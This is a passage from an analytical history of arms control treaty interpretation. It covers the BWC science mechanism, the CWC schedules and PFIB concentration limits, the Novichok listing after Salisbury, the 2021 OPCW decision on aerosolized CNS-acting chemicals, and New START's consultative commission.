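The proposed science mechanism could not interpret Article I. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) limits it to "advisory and consultative functions" and rules out any authority to make policy decisions. A Review Group, open to an expert from every party, would make a first assessment. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would then write findings and recommendations. Both would work by consensus but record minority views. The review conference would choose the broad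 themes, also by consensus, so one government could block a theme.

Delegates argued even over how often the experts should report. In the transcript of the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, Russia and Iran resisted annual reports to the parties' yearly meetings and insisted that the findings go to the review conference. The British delegate objected that scientific advice would lose much of its value if the parties had to wait up to five years for it. The next day, delegates settled on annual reports to the parties and a five-year compilation for the review conference.

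The mechanism could still help with interpretation by giving the parties a shared account of the facts. Its experts could explain, for example, that a new method produces a toxin without any living cells, or that a certain quantity of an agent is more than vaccine research requires. The parties would then find it harder to claim they did not understand the technology. The draft also proposes a new group on compliance and verification, which would face the old question of what inspectors should look for.

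The next review conference is due in 2027 and the one after that in 2032. If the experts reported in 2028 that a new technique had made it harder to distinguish a toxin from an ordinary drug, the parties would probably have to wait until 2032 to agree on how Article I applied, unless they called a special conference. In practice, any one of the 189 parties could then block the agreement.

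## Chemical weapons lists and concentration limits, 1997–2020

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention could not agree on whether a list of agents would weaken their broad ban. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has both a broad ban and lists of chemicals, which determine what governments declare and where inspectors go. After the convention entered into force in April 1997, the parties took more than twelve years to settle how these lists apply to diluted chemicals, but only thirteen months in 2018 and 2019 to add a new group of nerve agents.

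### The ban and the schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals "through its chemical action on life processes". The general purpose criterion applies here too, and the permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection and law enforcement. The definition covers ordinary industrial chemicals and ones that nobody has invented yet. Chemistry World points out that the use of chlorine in Syria broke the convention, although chlorine is on none of the lists.

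Inspectors cannot visit every plant that handles toxic chemicals, so the convention's Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules. Governments must declare the sites that work with listed chemicals above certain amounts, and the OPCW can inspect many of those sites.

| Schedule | Contents | What triggers a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents such as sarin, VX and mustard gas, and some of their precursors (ingredients) | Running a facility that makes them for a permitted purpose |
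| 2A | Three toxic chemicals: amiton, PFIB and BZ | More than 1 kg of BZ, or 100 kg of either of the others, in a year |
| 2B | Precursors such as thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas | More than 1 tonne in a year |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | More than 30 tonnes in a year |

The amounts come from two sets of UK government instructions for British companies, *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) and *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025). The OPCW may inspect a Schedule 2 site once it passes ten times the declaration amount. For PFIB, this inspection threshold is 1 tonne.

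According to the annex, as printed in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A chemical can be a weapon without appearing in any of the three schedules, and a listed chemical can be legal in some settings, such as a small sample of sarin in a laboratory that tests gas masks.

Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference, in which every party has one vote, may decide any question related to the convention. The smaller Executive Council supervises the inspectors, considers concerns about compliance and must follow the Conference's decisions. The Council can recommend a change to the schedules of chemicals but cannot impose one on a party that objects.

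If the Conference cannot reach consensus, its chair delays the vote for 24 hours and tries again to secure agreement. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The Council needs two-thirds of all its 41 members, or 28 votes, so an abstention there has the same effect as a vote against.

### Twelve years on diluted chemicals

The convention generally did not require plants to declare mixtures with a "low concentration" of a Schedule 2 chemical, unless someone could recover enough of the chemical to threaten the convention's purpose. It gave no percentage for "low concentration" and left the Conference to approve guidelines.

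The missing concentration limit mattered most for PFIB, a poisonous gas produced as waste in making fluoromonomers, the raw material for nonstick coatings and similar plastics. A factory can unintentionally produce a large amount of PFIB each year, at low concentration in its waste. A strict limit would require such factories to measure their waste, file declarations and perhaps receive inspectors, while a loose limit could let a large quantity of a potential weapon go unreported because it was diluted.

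Some governments set their own limits before the guidelines were agreed. In October 1998 the US Congress prohibited routine reporting and inspection of mixtures containing less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical, and US regulations then set the limit at 30 percent. Japan also chose 30 percent. These governments had their own laws to defend when negotiators later discussed a common figure.

The Conference settled the concentration limits for Schedules 2B and 3 in May 2000, but Schedule 2A was harder because its chemicals are more dangerous. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent experts, gave technical advice in early 2001. In March 2004 the British diplomat leading the talks circulated a paper on the risk that PFIB, a Schedule 2A chemical, would spread as a weapon. According to a US diplomatic cable on WikiLeaks (2004), Japan was unconvinced, and its delegates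 said they would need much more information to justify changing Japanese law. They called a 0.1 percent limit impractical because any plant that breaks down fluoropolymers with heat produces PFIB as a by-product.

The cable gives only the American view of one meeting, but the disagreement makes sense. A country without a fluoropolymer industry could support a strict limit with no burden on itself, while Japan would have had to regulate working factories. Scientific advice could establish how easily someone might recover PFIB from waste, but not how much paperwork that risk justified.

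In 2008 the convention's second review conference noted "with concern" that the parties still had no answer. The Conference finally adopted one on December 2, 2009, in the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A* Chemicals* (2009). The guidelines combine a percentage with a quantity. For PFIB they work as follows, beside the American rule that took effect in July 2023:

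| PFIB in the mixture | 2009 guidelines | US rule since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | No declaration | No declaration |
| More than 1%, up to 10% | Declaration at 1 tonne or more of PFIB a year | No declaration below 10% |
| More than 10% | Declaration above 100 kg of PFIB a year | Declaration above 100 kg of PFIB a year |

A factory that produces 10 tonnes of waste a year, 8 percent of it PFIB, makes 800 kg of PFIB. That is less than a tonne, so the guidelines require no declaration. If the factory expands to 15 tonnes of the same waste, it makes 1,200 kg of PFIB and must declare it. If the same 1,200 kg were spread through 133 tonnes of waste, the concentration would be 0.9 percent and the factory would again be exempt. Anyone who wanted the PFIB would have to process all 133 tonnes to get it, which is presumably why the parties could accept the exemption.

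The figures look like a compromise. One percent is ten times looser than the limit Japan rejected in 2004, but far stricter than 30 percent. The quantity test also exempts smaller producers in the middle band.

The treaty had assigned the Conference the task of setting these guidelines, so no party could plausibly call them an amendment. But the decision only asked governments to apply them "as soon as practicable" through their own legal processes. The OPCW sent out its *Fourth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2014) nearly five years later. In its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025), it was still asking governments whether they had applied the guidelines and, if not, whether they expected to.

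The United States took more than thirteen years to lower its concentration limit. The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2023) cut it from 30 to 10 percent, the lowest the 1998 statute allowed. An American factory with 1,200 kg of PFIB at 8 percent therefore still does not have to declare it under this rule, although the guidelines call for a declaration.

The delay probably did little practical harm. The US Commerce Department expected the new rule to produce few extra reports, if any, partly because fluoromonomer plants already face declarations and inspections under the convention's rules for other organic chemicals. Throughout the delay, a government that collected PFIB to gas people would still have broken the convention, whatever the concentration.

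### Adding Novichok agents after Salisbury

On March 4, 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy and double agent, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. That June, two residents of nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020, *Updating the CWC*). One of them, Dawn Sturgess, sprayed its contents on her wrists and died nine days after falling ill.

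OPCW analysis confirmed the identity of the chemical used in the Salisbury attack, a Novichok agent that was on none of the schedules. The Soviet Union had developed the Novichok group during the Cold War, before the convention existed, so the schedules had been incomplete from the start. The general purpose criterion already covered these agents, so the attack was a breach even without an update to Schedule 1.

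Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides two ways to change the text. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference, which meets only if a third of the parties support considering the proposal. A majority of all parties must then vote for it, with none voting against, and every state that voted in favor must ratify it. Changes to the Annex on Chemicals follow a simplified procedure, with no ratification or veto. Until 2018 the parties had never used this procedure to update the annex's schedules.

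The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals. Six weeks later, Russia made a rival proposal to add five. Both proposals covered the nerve agent used in the Salisbury attack.

| Step in Article XV | US–Canadian–Dutch proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A party sends its text to the OPCW's director-general | October 16, 2018 | November 29, 2018 |
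| The director-general evaluates the consequences, within 60 days of receipt | December 14, 2018 | January 29, 2019 |
| The Council examines the proposal and makes a recommendation, within 90 days | January 14, 2019: recommends adoption | February 25, 2019: votes and does not adopt it |
| The recommendation stands unless a party objects within 90 days | April 9, 2019: Russia objects | April 9, 2019: Burundi objects |
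| After an objection, the Conference decides at its next session | November 27, 2019: adopts it | November 27, 2019: adopts a modified version |
| The change enters into force 180 days after official notice | June 7, 2020 | June 7, 2020 |

Russia's objection delayed the first proposal by about eight months. If no party had objected, the change would have passed in April 2019 and taken effect around October. Russia could not block the proposal alone, because two-thirds of the voting members could have adopted it at the Conference.

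Despite the two rival proposals, the dispute over Russia's list was fairly narrow. The CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019) reports that many delegations were content with the first four families but doubted that the fifth met the criteria for Schedule 1. The delegates could argue about this on fairly technical grounds, because the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Chemicals* directs the parties to consider whether anyone has developed or used a chemical as a weapon, and whether it otherwise poses a high risk, for example because its structure closely resembles that of an agent already listed.

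The four sponsoring governments consulted with the OPCW's staff over the summer. McLeish writes in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, a chapter in an arms control yearbook, that Russia dropped the fifth family in September. The Conference adopted both proposals in parallel and by consensus.

The possibility of a vote probably helped bring about the deal. Russia would have needed more than a third of the votes to block the Western proposal, whereas a deal put some of the chemicals it had proposed on the list. Russia also did not have to concede anything about who had carried out the poisoning, because schedule entries only identify chemicals.

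The combined text has four new entries. Two are the Western families, which also cover several of the chemicals on Russia's list. The other two came from Russia and are a single related agent and a group of carbamates, a chemically different class.

A family entry describes a molecular structure with side chains of varying length, so a chemist cannot avoid it by making one chain slightly longer. One of the new families has four positions for such chains and covers more than 6,000 chemicals, even counting only unbranched chains of up to ten carbon atoms. The entry for a single agent covers only that agent, and close relatives of it remain unlisted. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes later work by Koblentz on how unevenly international controls cover Novichok agents and their precursors.

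### What listing added

Consider a defense laboratory that made a few grams of a Novichok agent in May 2020 to test protective suits. This was legal, because the purpose was protective and the quantity fitted it, but nobody had to tell the OPCW. From June 7 the same work was still legal, but the government had to report it. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set out the new duties:

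- A government had to declare a previously undeclared laboratory by October 2, 2020, if it meant to continue the work in 2021.
- It had to conclude an agreement with the OPCW on how inspections there would work, and inspectors would visit as soon as possible.
- It had to report each year on what the laboratory had done and what it planned to do.
- It had to notify the OPCW before sending any of the agent to another party.

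If the laboratory had instead made the agent for an assassination, it would have broken the convention in May as well as in June. Listing the agent made such a program harder to explain away, because inspectors who found an undeclared stock after the deadlines could show a breach of the reporting rules without first proving what the stock was for.

The convention did not specify when a laboratory already working with a newly listed agent had to declare itself, so the OPCW's staff derived the October date in this guidance from the deadline for the next annual declaration. They also decided that a declared laboratory already doing such work need not stop for 180 days to update its paperwork. These interpretations were sensible and did not change what the convention prohibits.

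### Updating a list and reinterpreting a ban

When the parties update a schedule, they change the treaty's text from a fixed date for every party, including any that voted against the change. They can do this without agreeing on whether anyone has broken the ban. Reinterpreting a prohibition leaves the text unchanged but reopens what it has meant all along, so a new reading may turn conduct that a government has defended for years into a violation. Governments therefore resist reinterpretation harder, and an outvoted party can deny that a majority has changed its obligations.

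The entries on a list also need interpreting. Chemists can replace some atoms in a listed nerve agent with heavier isotopes, which gives the molecule a different registry number, but it is still a nerve agent. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, consulted in 2016, recommended treating such versions as belonging to the same schedule as the original.

Frequent updates may also mislead people about the ban. The Arms Control Association's headline *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* describes the schedules as a list of banned chemicals, which the annex states they are not. A reader could reasonably conclude that Novichok agents were legal weapons until 2020. Opponents of lists in the biological weapons talks had worried about this kind of misunderstanding.

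The Conference agreed on the schedules but remained divided over the OPCW's powers. In June 2018 a majority had authorized the organization to identify who had used chemical weapons, but Russia maintained that the convention gave the OPCW no such authority. On November 29, 2019, two days after agreeing on the schedules, the Conference voted 106 to 19, with 17 abstentions, to approve a budget that funded this work. Russia and China voted against it.

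## The 2021 OPCW decision on aerosolized central-nervous-system-acting chemicals

In November 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to its schedules by consensus. Two years later they voted on how to interpret the convention's ban, deciding whether police may spray people with drugs that knock them out. The decision passed by 85 votes to 10, and some of the governments that voted against it maintain that it changed nothing.

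### The law enforcement exemption

One purpose for which governments may lawfully use toxic chemicals under the convention is "law enforcement including domestic riot control". Police may therefore use tear gas and other riot control agents, which the convention defines as unscheduled chemicals that rapidly cause "sensory irritation or disabling physical effects which disappear within a short time" after exposure ends. The convention prohibits using these agents as a method of warfare.

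The convention does not define law enforcement or specify whether police may use a toxic chemical that is not a riot control agent. The word "including" suggests that they may, because law enforcement is broader than riot control, as Dando points out in *Advances in Science and Technology*. The usual example of chemicals used for law enforcement but not riot control is the drugs in a lethal injection.

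The dispute concerned chemicals that act on the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord). They include fentanyl and related opioid painkillers, the sedative dexmedetomidine, and BZ, a Schedule 2A chemical that causes stupor and hallucinations. Tear gas stings the eyes and airways, so people run from it, but someone unconscious from fentanyl cannot leave and keeps breathing it in.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted riot control agents to be the only chemicals police could use. A permissive government could argue that police may use any chemical that suits the job, and that each government decides for itself which chemicals do. A middle position is that other chemicals may be lawful if police can use them without a serious risk of killing people.

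### The Moscow theater siege

On October 23, 2002, about 40 armed Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theater and threatened to blow it up unless Russia withdrew from Chechnya. Three days later Russian special forces released a chemical through the ventilation system, stormed the building and killed the militants. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the chemical. Officials had not told the medical crews what the chemical was, and the crews were slow to treat many of the unconscious hostages.

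The Russian health minister said a few days later that the agent was a fentanyl derivative and that the convention did not ban it. The government did not publish the formula. In 2012, chemists at Porton Down, the British defense laboratory, reported finding carfentanil and remifentanil on the clothing of two survivors, and a breakdown product of carfentanil in a third survivor's urine. Veterinarians use carfentanil to sedate very large animals, and doctors use remifentanil as a short-acting painkiller during surgery.

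The chemical killed around 15 percent of the hostages, and better medical care would have prevented only some of those deaths. Supporters of such agents can point out that the militants never set off their explosives, which might have killed everyone. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the decision to use the chemical was not disproportionate, but found that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue badly. The court did not rule on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

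### The Scientific Advisory Board and the safety margin

In 2003 the Red Cross told the convention's first review conference that it was alarmed by police and military interest in these chemicals. Switzerland brought the matter to the OPCW in a 2008 paper, and Australia joined the effort in 2014. By late 2015, 23 governments were asking others to state their positions. In 2021 the expert report *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19* still treated the question as open and recommended national moratoria until the OPCW answered it.

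The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board found in 2014 that only 17 of 59 chemicals put forward as riot control agents met the definition. In a 2018 report, it advised that chemicals acting on the central nervous system did not meet it either, because their effects are not usually confined to temporary irritation. The Board added that these chemicals "can have a very low safety margin when delivered as an aerosol", because an aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently to the same dose, and police need the drug to work fast.

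A hypothetical example shows how these problems compound. Suppose one unit of a drug puts a typical adult to sleep and ten units stop that person's breathing. In a theater, the air near a vent might carry five times as much of the drug as the air in a far corner. To knock out a gunman in that corner before he can set off a bomb, police might need to deliver two units there. Someone near a vent would then get ten, which could kill a typical adult and is three times the lethal dose for a hostage who is three times as sensitive. An anesthetist avoids the problem by adjusting the dose for one patient and helping that patient breathe.

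The Board did not recommend a ban, as the Russian Federation's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) stressed. It had told the parties that technical discussion was "exhausted". It was reasonable for the scientists to stop there, because they could estimate how many hostages an aerosol might kill but could not say whether the treaty allowed police to take that risk.

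In October 2019, the United States, Australia, Switzerland and 19 other governments proposed a draft decision for the Executive Council to recommend and the Conference to adopt. The Council postponed it three times in 2020.

The sponsors could have proposed adding the chemicals to Schedule 1 instead. The convention allows Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, so police could not have used them at all. But hospital painkillers would have come under the convention's strictest controls, and any drug missing from the list would have stayed in dispute.

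### What the Conference decided

The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (C-26/DEC.10, 2021) is two pages long and has five operative paragraphs.

The Conference decides in paragraph 1 that the aerosolized use of these chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The preamble bases this on the convention's requirement that the type and quantity of a chemical fit the purpose. Paragraph 1 mentions only use, but it also affects stockpiles. If spraying hostages with fentanyl is not a permitted purpose, a canister that police keep for doing so is a chemical weapon, and the convention bans making or keeping it.

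The decision neither lists the chemicals nor formally defines them. The preamble describes them as acting "primarily" on the central nervous system, with effects that usually go beyond temporary irritation. This is clear enough to include fentanyl and exclude ordinary tear gas, but it leaves room for argument about a chemical that both acts on the central nervous system and causes temporary irritation.

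Paragraph 2 does not address other permitted purposes, such as medicine and research. The decision covers only aerosols, so police use of the same drugs by dart, injection or drugged meal remains as lawful or unlawful as it was before. An aerosol consists of fine droplets or particles suspended in air, so a government might argue that paragraph 1 does not cover a true anesthetic gas. The Red Cross position would have closed these gaps. The sponsors may have chosen the narrower text because the Board's evidence concerned aerosols, or because that text could win votes more easily.

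In paragraph 3, the Conference asks the Board to keep following the science and to report at least before every review conference, because the understanding rests on "the current state of scientific and technological progress". This follows from the sponsors' argument that nobody can use these aerosols safely now. It also allows for future drugs. Dando recalls that two papers in 1998 led to the discovery of orexin, a brain chemical involved in sleep and waking, and that this work later led to a new insomnia drug. If chemists found a sleep agent that hardly affected breathing, a government could ask the Conference to reconsider. But the understanding has no expiry date and the Board can only advise, so paragraph 1 stands until the Conference adopts something else.

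Paragraph 4 counts munitions and devices as chemical weapons if they are designed to cause death or other harm by releasing toxic chemicals, including aerosolized ones that act on the central nervous system. In March, Russian ambassador Shulgin (2021) had objected in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* that this could cover hospital equipment that gives patients an aerosol painkiller before surgery. The objection was weak because nobody designs that equipment to cause harm, but the sponsors still tightened the wording. The OPCW Council's text had referred to "toxic chemicals", while the Conference's version refers to those in Article II(1)(a), which excludes chemicals meant for permitted purposes such as medicine.

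Paragraph 5 only takes note of a report on the decision's costs.

### Two votes and two ways of counting

Before the Council voted on March 11, 2021, Russia moved to postpone the matter to the next session, complaining that the sponsors had circulated their latest revision on the evening of March 9. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Sixth Session of the Executive Council* (2021), only China, India, Iran and Pakistan voted with Russia to postpone, and 27 members voted against.

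The Council then adopted its recommendation, EC-96/DEC.7, with 28 votes, the minimum it needed. Senegal, which had abstained on the postponement, provided the 28th. Dando had counted nine governments that supported action in 2017 but did not back the draft in October 2020. Six of them were on the Council in March 2021, and all voted yes. The Philippines abstained despite co-sponsoring the draft.

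The Conference voted on December 1. By then the draft had 52 sponsors, according to the OPCW (2021).

| | Executive Council, March 2021 | Conference, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| In favor | 28 | 85 |
| Against | 3 | 10 |
| Abstaining | 10 | 33 |
| Two-thirds of what | All 41 members | The 95 members that voted yes or no |
| Votes needed | 28 | 64 |

The Conference needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting", which excludes abstentions and absent delegations, as The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* explains. Of the 95 members that voted, 85 supported the decision, 21 more than the 64 required. If abstentions had counted, the total would have been 128 and the threshold 86, so the decision would have failed by one vote. If the Conference had used the Council's rule, which counts every member, the decision would have needed votes from 129 of the 193 parties.

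The 85 governments in favor made up 89 percent of those that voted for or against, but only 44 percent of all parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) lists 152 parties as attending, so 24 of them neither voted nor abstained, including Syria, which had lost its voting rights that April.

### The sponsors' case and the objections

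The sponsors maintained that they were explaining the convention as it stood. Walker-Nederkoorn (2021), speaking for Switzerland in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn*, told the Conference that the draft decision "does not create new legal obligations" and did not restrict research or medicine. He regretted the lack of consensus but thought a vote was justified after more than a decade of discussion.

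On the day of the vote, however, the Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) publicly described the decision as calling for such use to be "forbidden" in national law enforcement. The two descriptions are compatible if the convention already forbade it, but a government that had read the convention differently would see the decision as a new ban.

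Russia's main complaint was that nobody knew which chemicals the decision covered. Shulgin later put the number at about 10,000, including many that farmers and drug companies use, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. Russia expected governments to need new export licenses for such chemicals and new rules for their police. It also worried about overlap with the UN drug treaties, which already control fentanyl and have their own lists. It argued that without definitions, any party could accuse another of a breach.

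Russia's objection about accusations had some merit, but its objection about trade was weaker. The decision does not restrict selling painkillers to hospitals, although governments that want to stop them from being diverted to police weapons might ask exporters more questions.

Some of the other Russian arguments conflicted with the treaty or with each other. Shulgin told the Council that the convention clearly named the chemical weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas, and that the new category had no basis in the Annex on Chemicals. But the annex specifies that its schedules do not define chemical weapons. The *Questions and Answers* paper criticized Western research on incapacitating drugs as contrary to the convention because such drugs fell "under the definition of chemical weapons", which is close to what the sponsors were arguing. The same paper warned that counterterrorism forces had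 no alternative to an inhaled agent for stopping people quickly and reversibly, and called law enforcement a "strictly internal affair of each State". If each government could define law enforcement for itself, the exemption could cover almost any domestic use of toxic chemicals.

Russia proposed instead that the parties remove the 42 unsuitable chemicals from the list of riot control agents, define the disputed terms, list the chemicals to be covered, consult the UN drug control bodies, and then amend the convention. This would have produced a clearer rule, but a single vote against an ordinary amendment defeats it, so the procedure would in effect have given Russia a veto.

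Iran, China, Russia and Syria argued in the *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021), delivered by Iran, that the Conference's decision was in effect an amendment to the convention. They called the decision "ultra vires", meaning beyond the Conference's powers, and concluded that it could have no legal effect on the parties' rights and obligations.

The governments that took neither side had milder reservations. India had voted for postponement in the Council and abstained on both texts. Rawat (2021), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Pradeep Kumar Rawat*, told the Conference's general debate that more consultation could produce better understanding and consensus. Pakistan, which also abstained, had suggested in 2020 that the parties handle the question as they had handled the Novichok agents, by talking until everyone could agree.

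The members of the CSTO, the Russian-led military alliance, had jointly urged the sponsors to use the amendment procedure, according to TASS, but they split in the vote. Russia, Belarus and Tajikistan voted no, while Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan abstained.

Some states that voted yes also qualified their support. Mexico said in its *Statement by the Delegation of the United Mexican States* (2021) that it had voted in favor to support further discussion, and that the parties should still consider the objectors' points. France, in its *Statement by the Delegation of the French Republic* (2021), encouraged more talks to bring views closer together. Neither government rejected paragraph 1, but both seemed to regard the matter as unfinished.

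### Whether the decision binds those who voted no

Ten parties voted against the decision, so it is not a subsequent agreement under the law of treaties and can serve at most as a supplementary means of interpretation.

The abstentions weaken it further because their meaning is unclear. Quinn (2021) reports in *OPCW*, a summary of the session, that several governments abstained from roll-call votes because they wanted decisions by consensus. That reason concerns procedure and doesn't show what they thought of spraying fentanyl. An abstention can also be a refusal, as when the delegate of Laos explained that its abstention on another vote at the same session was "meant to reject" the disputed paragraphs.

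Courts do not always require unanimity. According to a United Nations commentary on treaty interpretation, the European Court of Human Rights once relied on "practically universal agreement" among the parties to its convention, despite two possible exceptions. But that court was looking at years of consistent practice, whereas the 2021 OPCW decision drew open objections from states including China and Russia.

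The sponsors could instead rely on the Conference's power under Article VIII to decide questions related to the convention, by vote if necessary. This answers part of the ultra vires argument, since the Conference was plainly entitled to discuss the matter and vote. It is less clear that a power to take decisions includes a power to impose an interpretation on a party that rejects it. When the convention's drafters wanted the Conference to define a term, such as "low concentration", they explicitly gave it that job, which they did not do for "law enforcement".

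The sponsors also made it harder to argue that the decision is binding. South Korea's delegate told the Conference that it "does not create any obligations" and only identified a common understanding. If so, Russia's obligations come from the convention alone, and the vote is evidence of what 85 governments think the convention means.

If a government that voted against the decision sprayed carfentanil into a building to end another siege, its accusers could not win simply by citing the decision. They would have to show from Article II that this type of chemical is inconsistent with law enforcement, and the Board's finding would be their best evidence. The government could reply that police may lawfully use deadly force, so the risk of death alone cannot make a weapon unlawful. The accusers' best answer is that a police sniper aims at the gunman, while an aerosol also drugs the hostages,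 in doses nobody controls. That argument seems stronger, but it would be just as strong without the decision. A court might never hear the case, because disputes under the convention go to the International Court of Justice only if both sides consent.

The vote would matter more inside the OPCW. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights and privileges by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. A similar majority could treat the carfentanil attack as a breach and suspend the responsible government's rights and privileges, even if that government rejected the interpretation. Suspension could not make the government stop, but the objectors go too far in claiming that the decision has no effect.

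The decision would also make it very difficult for police in the 85 countries that supported it to defend using such an aerosol, though they may have been unlikely to use one anyway. Germany and Switzerland had declared in 2013 that their national laws allowed police only riot control agents, and the United States had said since that year that it did not develop or use incapacitating chemicals. Russia, which had used such an aerosol in the 2002 Moscow theater siege, voted against the decision.

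### Developments since the vote

Russia rejected the decision at once. According to TASS, its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said the decision would have no "legal or practical meaning" because the OPCW's governing bodies could act only by consensus. The convention's voting rules, however, allow them to act without consensus.

The review conference of May 2023, the first after the decision, gave the parties a chance to confirm or revise the understanding in an agreed text, but they could not agree on a final document. That November Russia, the draft's most active opponent, failed to win re-election to the Executive Council and so lost its vote there.

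In November 2025 a Russian deputy minister, Kirill Lysogorsky, again asked the parties to adopt a formal list of 17 riot control agents, according to TASS's *Russia calls on OPCW to create formal list of riot control agents*. Such a list would make it harder for a government to pass off another chemical as tear gas. It would not settle whether police may use chemicals other than riot control agents, unless the parties also agreed that the list covered every chemical allowed for law enforcement.

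Governments at the OPCW have since focused more on the war in Ukraine, where the organization has confirmed the riot control agent CS in samples from the front. In March 2026, the UK government accused Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals" in its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Russia denies using chemical weapons. The 2021 decision has little bearing on the CS cases, because CS is not one of the chemicals it covers and the convention already bans riot control agents as a method of warfare.

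## New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission, 2011–2026

New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had only two parties, so its Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) could make decisions only when the United States and Russia agreed. The SCC had worked the same way, whereas OPCW members could outvote Russia on the meaning of law enforcement. The BCC published eight agreements between 2012 and 2017, mostly about inspection equipment and missile test data. It did not settle either of the two main disputes over what the treaty covered, and from 2022 Russia refused to hold sessions.

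### What the treaty counted

From February 5, 2018, seven years after the treaty entered into force, each country had to stay within three limits:

- 700 deployed land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers.
- 1,550 warheads, counting those on deployed missiles plus one for each deployed bomber.
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not.

A launcher could be a silo, a mobile launch vehicle or a single tube on a submarine, and it counted as deployed if it held a missile. The third limit included empty launchers so that neither country could keep a large reserve of them and load them quickly.

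The Federation of American Scientists estimated that the submarine USS Alaska probably carried 20 missiles with 88 warheads in mid-2017. The submarine would have counted as 20 toward the first limit, 88 toward the second and 20 toward the third. If the navy had then removed the missiles for an overhaul, it would have counted only toward the third limit, still as 20.

The counting rule for bombers was more artificial. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so inspectors counting actual weapons would have found none. A conventional warhead on a long-range missile counted the same as a nuclear one. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that "warhead" in this treaty meant a unit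 of account.

### What the commission could do

Either government could put any question on the BCC's agenda. The US Department of Defense lists the BCC's main tasks as resolving questions about compliance, agreeing on measures to make the treaty work better, and dealing with new kinds of weapons. The two governments also needed the BCC's agreement to publish most of the data they received from each other.

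The commission's most unusual power was to change the Protocol, which held 90 definitions along with the rules for inspections, notifications and dismantling, as long as substantive rights and obligations stayed the same. It could clearly move the date of a yearly discussion, but it could not redefine "heavy bomber" to leave out one model, even though the definition was in the Protocol, because that would have let a country keep more bombers. In less clear cases, only the two governments that wanted the change decided whether it was allowed, although the US Senate could protest if they interpreted the limit too loosely.

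### Eight agreements

| No. | Date | Subject | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 7, 2012 | Test data | How to demonstrate recordings and playback equipment |
| 2 | February 7, 2012 | Test data | Which part of a missile's flight the shared data must cover |
| 3 | September 21, 2012 | Test data | A right to acquire the other side's playback equipment |
| 4 | September 21, 2012 | Inspections | Devices to detect tampering with stored radiation detectors |
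| 5 | February 28, 2014 | Inspections | A measuring device for covers on Trident II missiles |
| 6 | October 20, 2015 | Test data | A new deadline for the yearly discussion of test data |
| 7 | April 11, 2017 | Inspections | A revised list of US radiation detectors, and rules for guarding and repairing them |
| 8 | October 24, 2017 | Data exchange | Special reporting dates for 2018 |

Half of the agreements concerned telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. The first was the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012). Agreement No. 2 came closest to a definition, requiring data from the ignition of the first stage until the missile received the command to release its payload, or until one second after the control system failed. No. 3 listed American equipment in detail, including a keyboard, a mouse and two interface cables.

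The inspection agreements dealt with suspicion about equipment. Inspectors used neutron detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Under Agreement No. 7, if a detector also measured any other kind of radiation, the inspectors had to take it out of the country, presumably because the extra readings might reveal how a warhead was built.

The BCC used its power over the Protocol for the last three agreements. The regular reporting period would have ended on February 28, 2018, but the limits took effect on February 5. In Agreement No. 8, the parties agreed to report their forces as of February 5, so the figures would show whether each had met the limits that day.

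All eight agreements took effect on signature, without a vote in either legislature. They made the treaty easier to run, but none settled whether a disputed weapon counted toward a limit.

### Measuring the cover on a Trident missile

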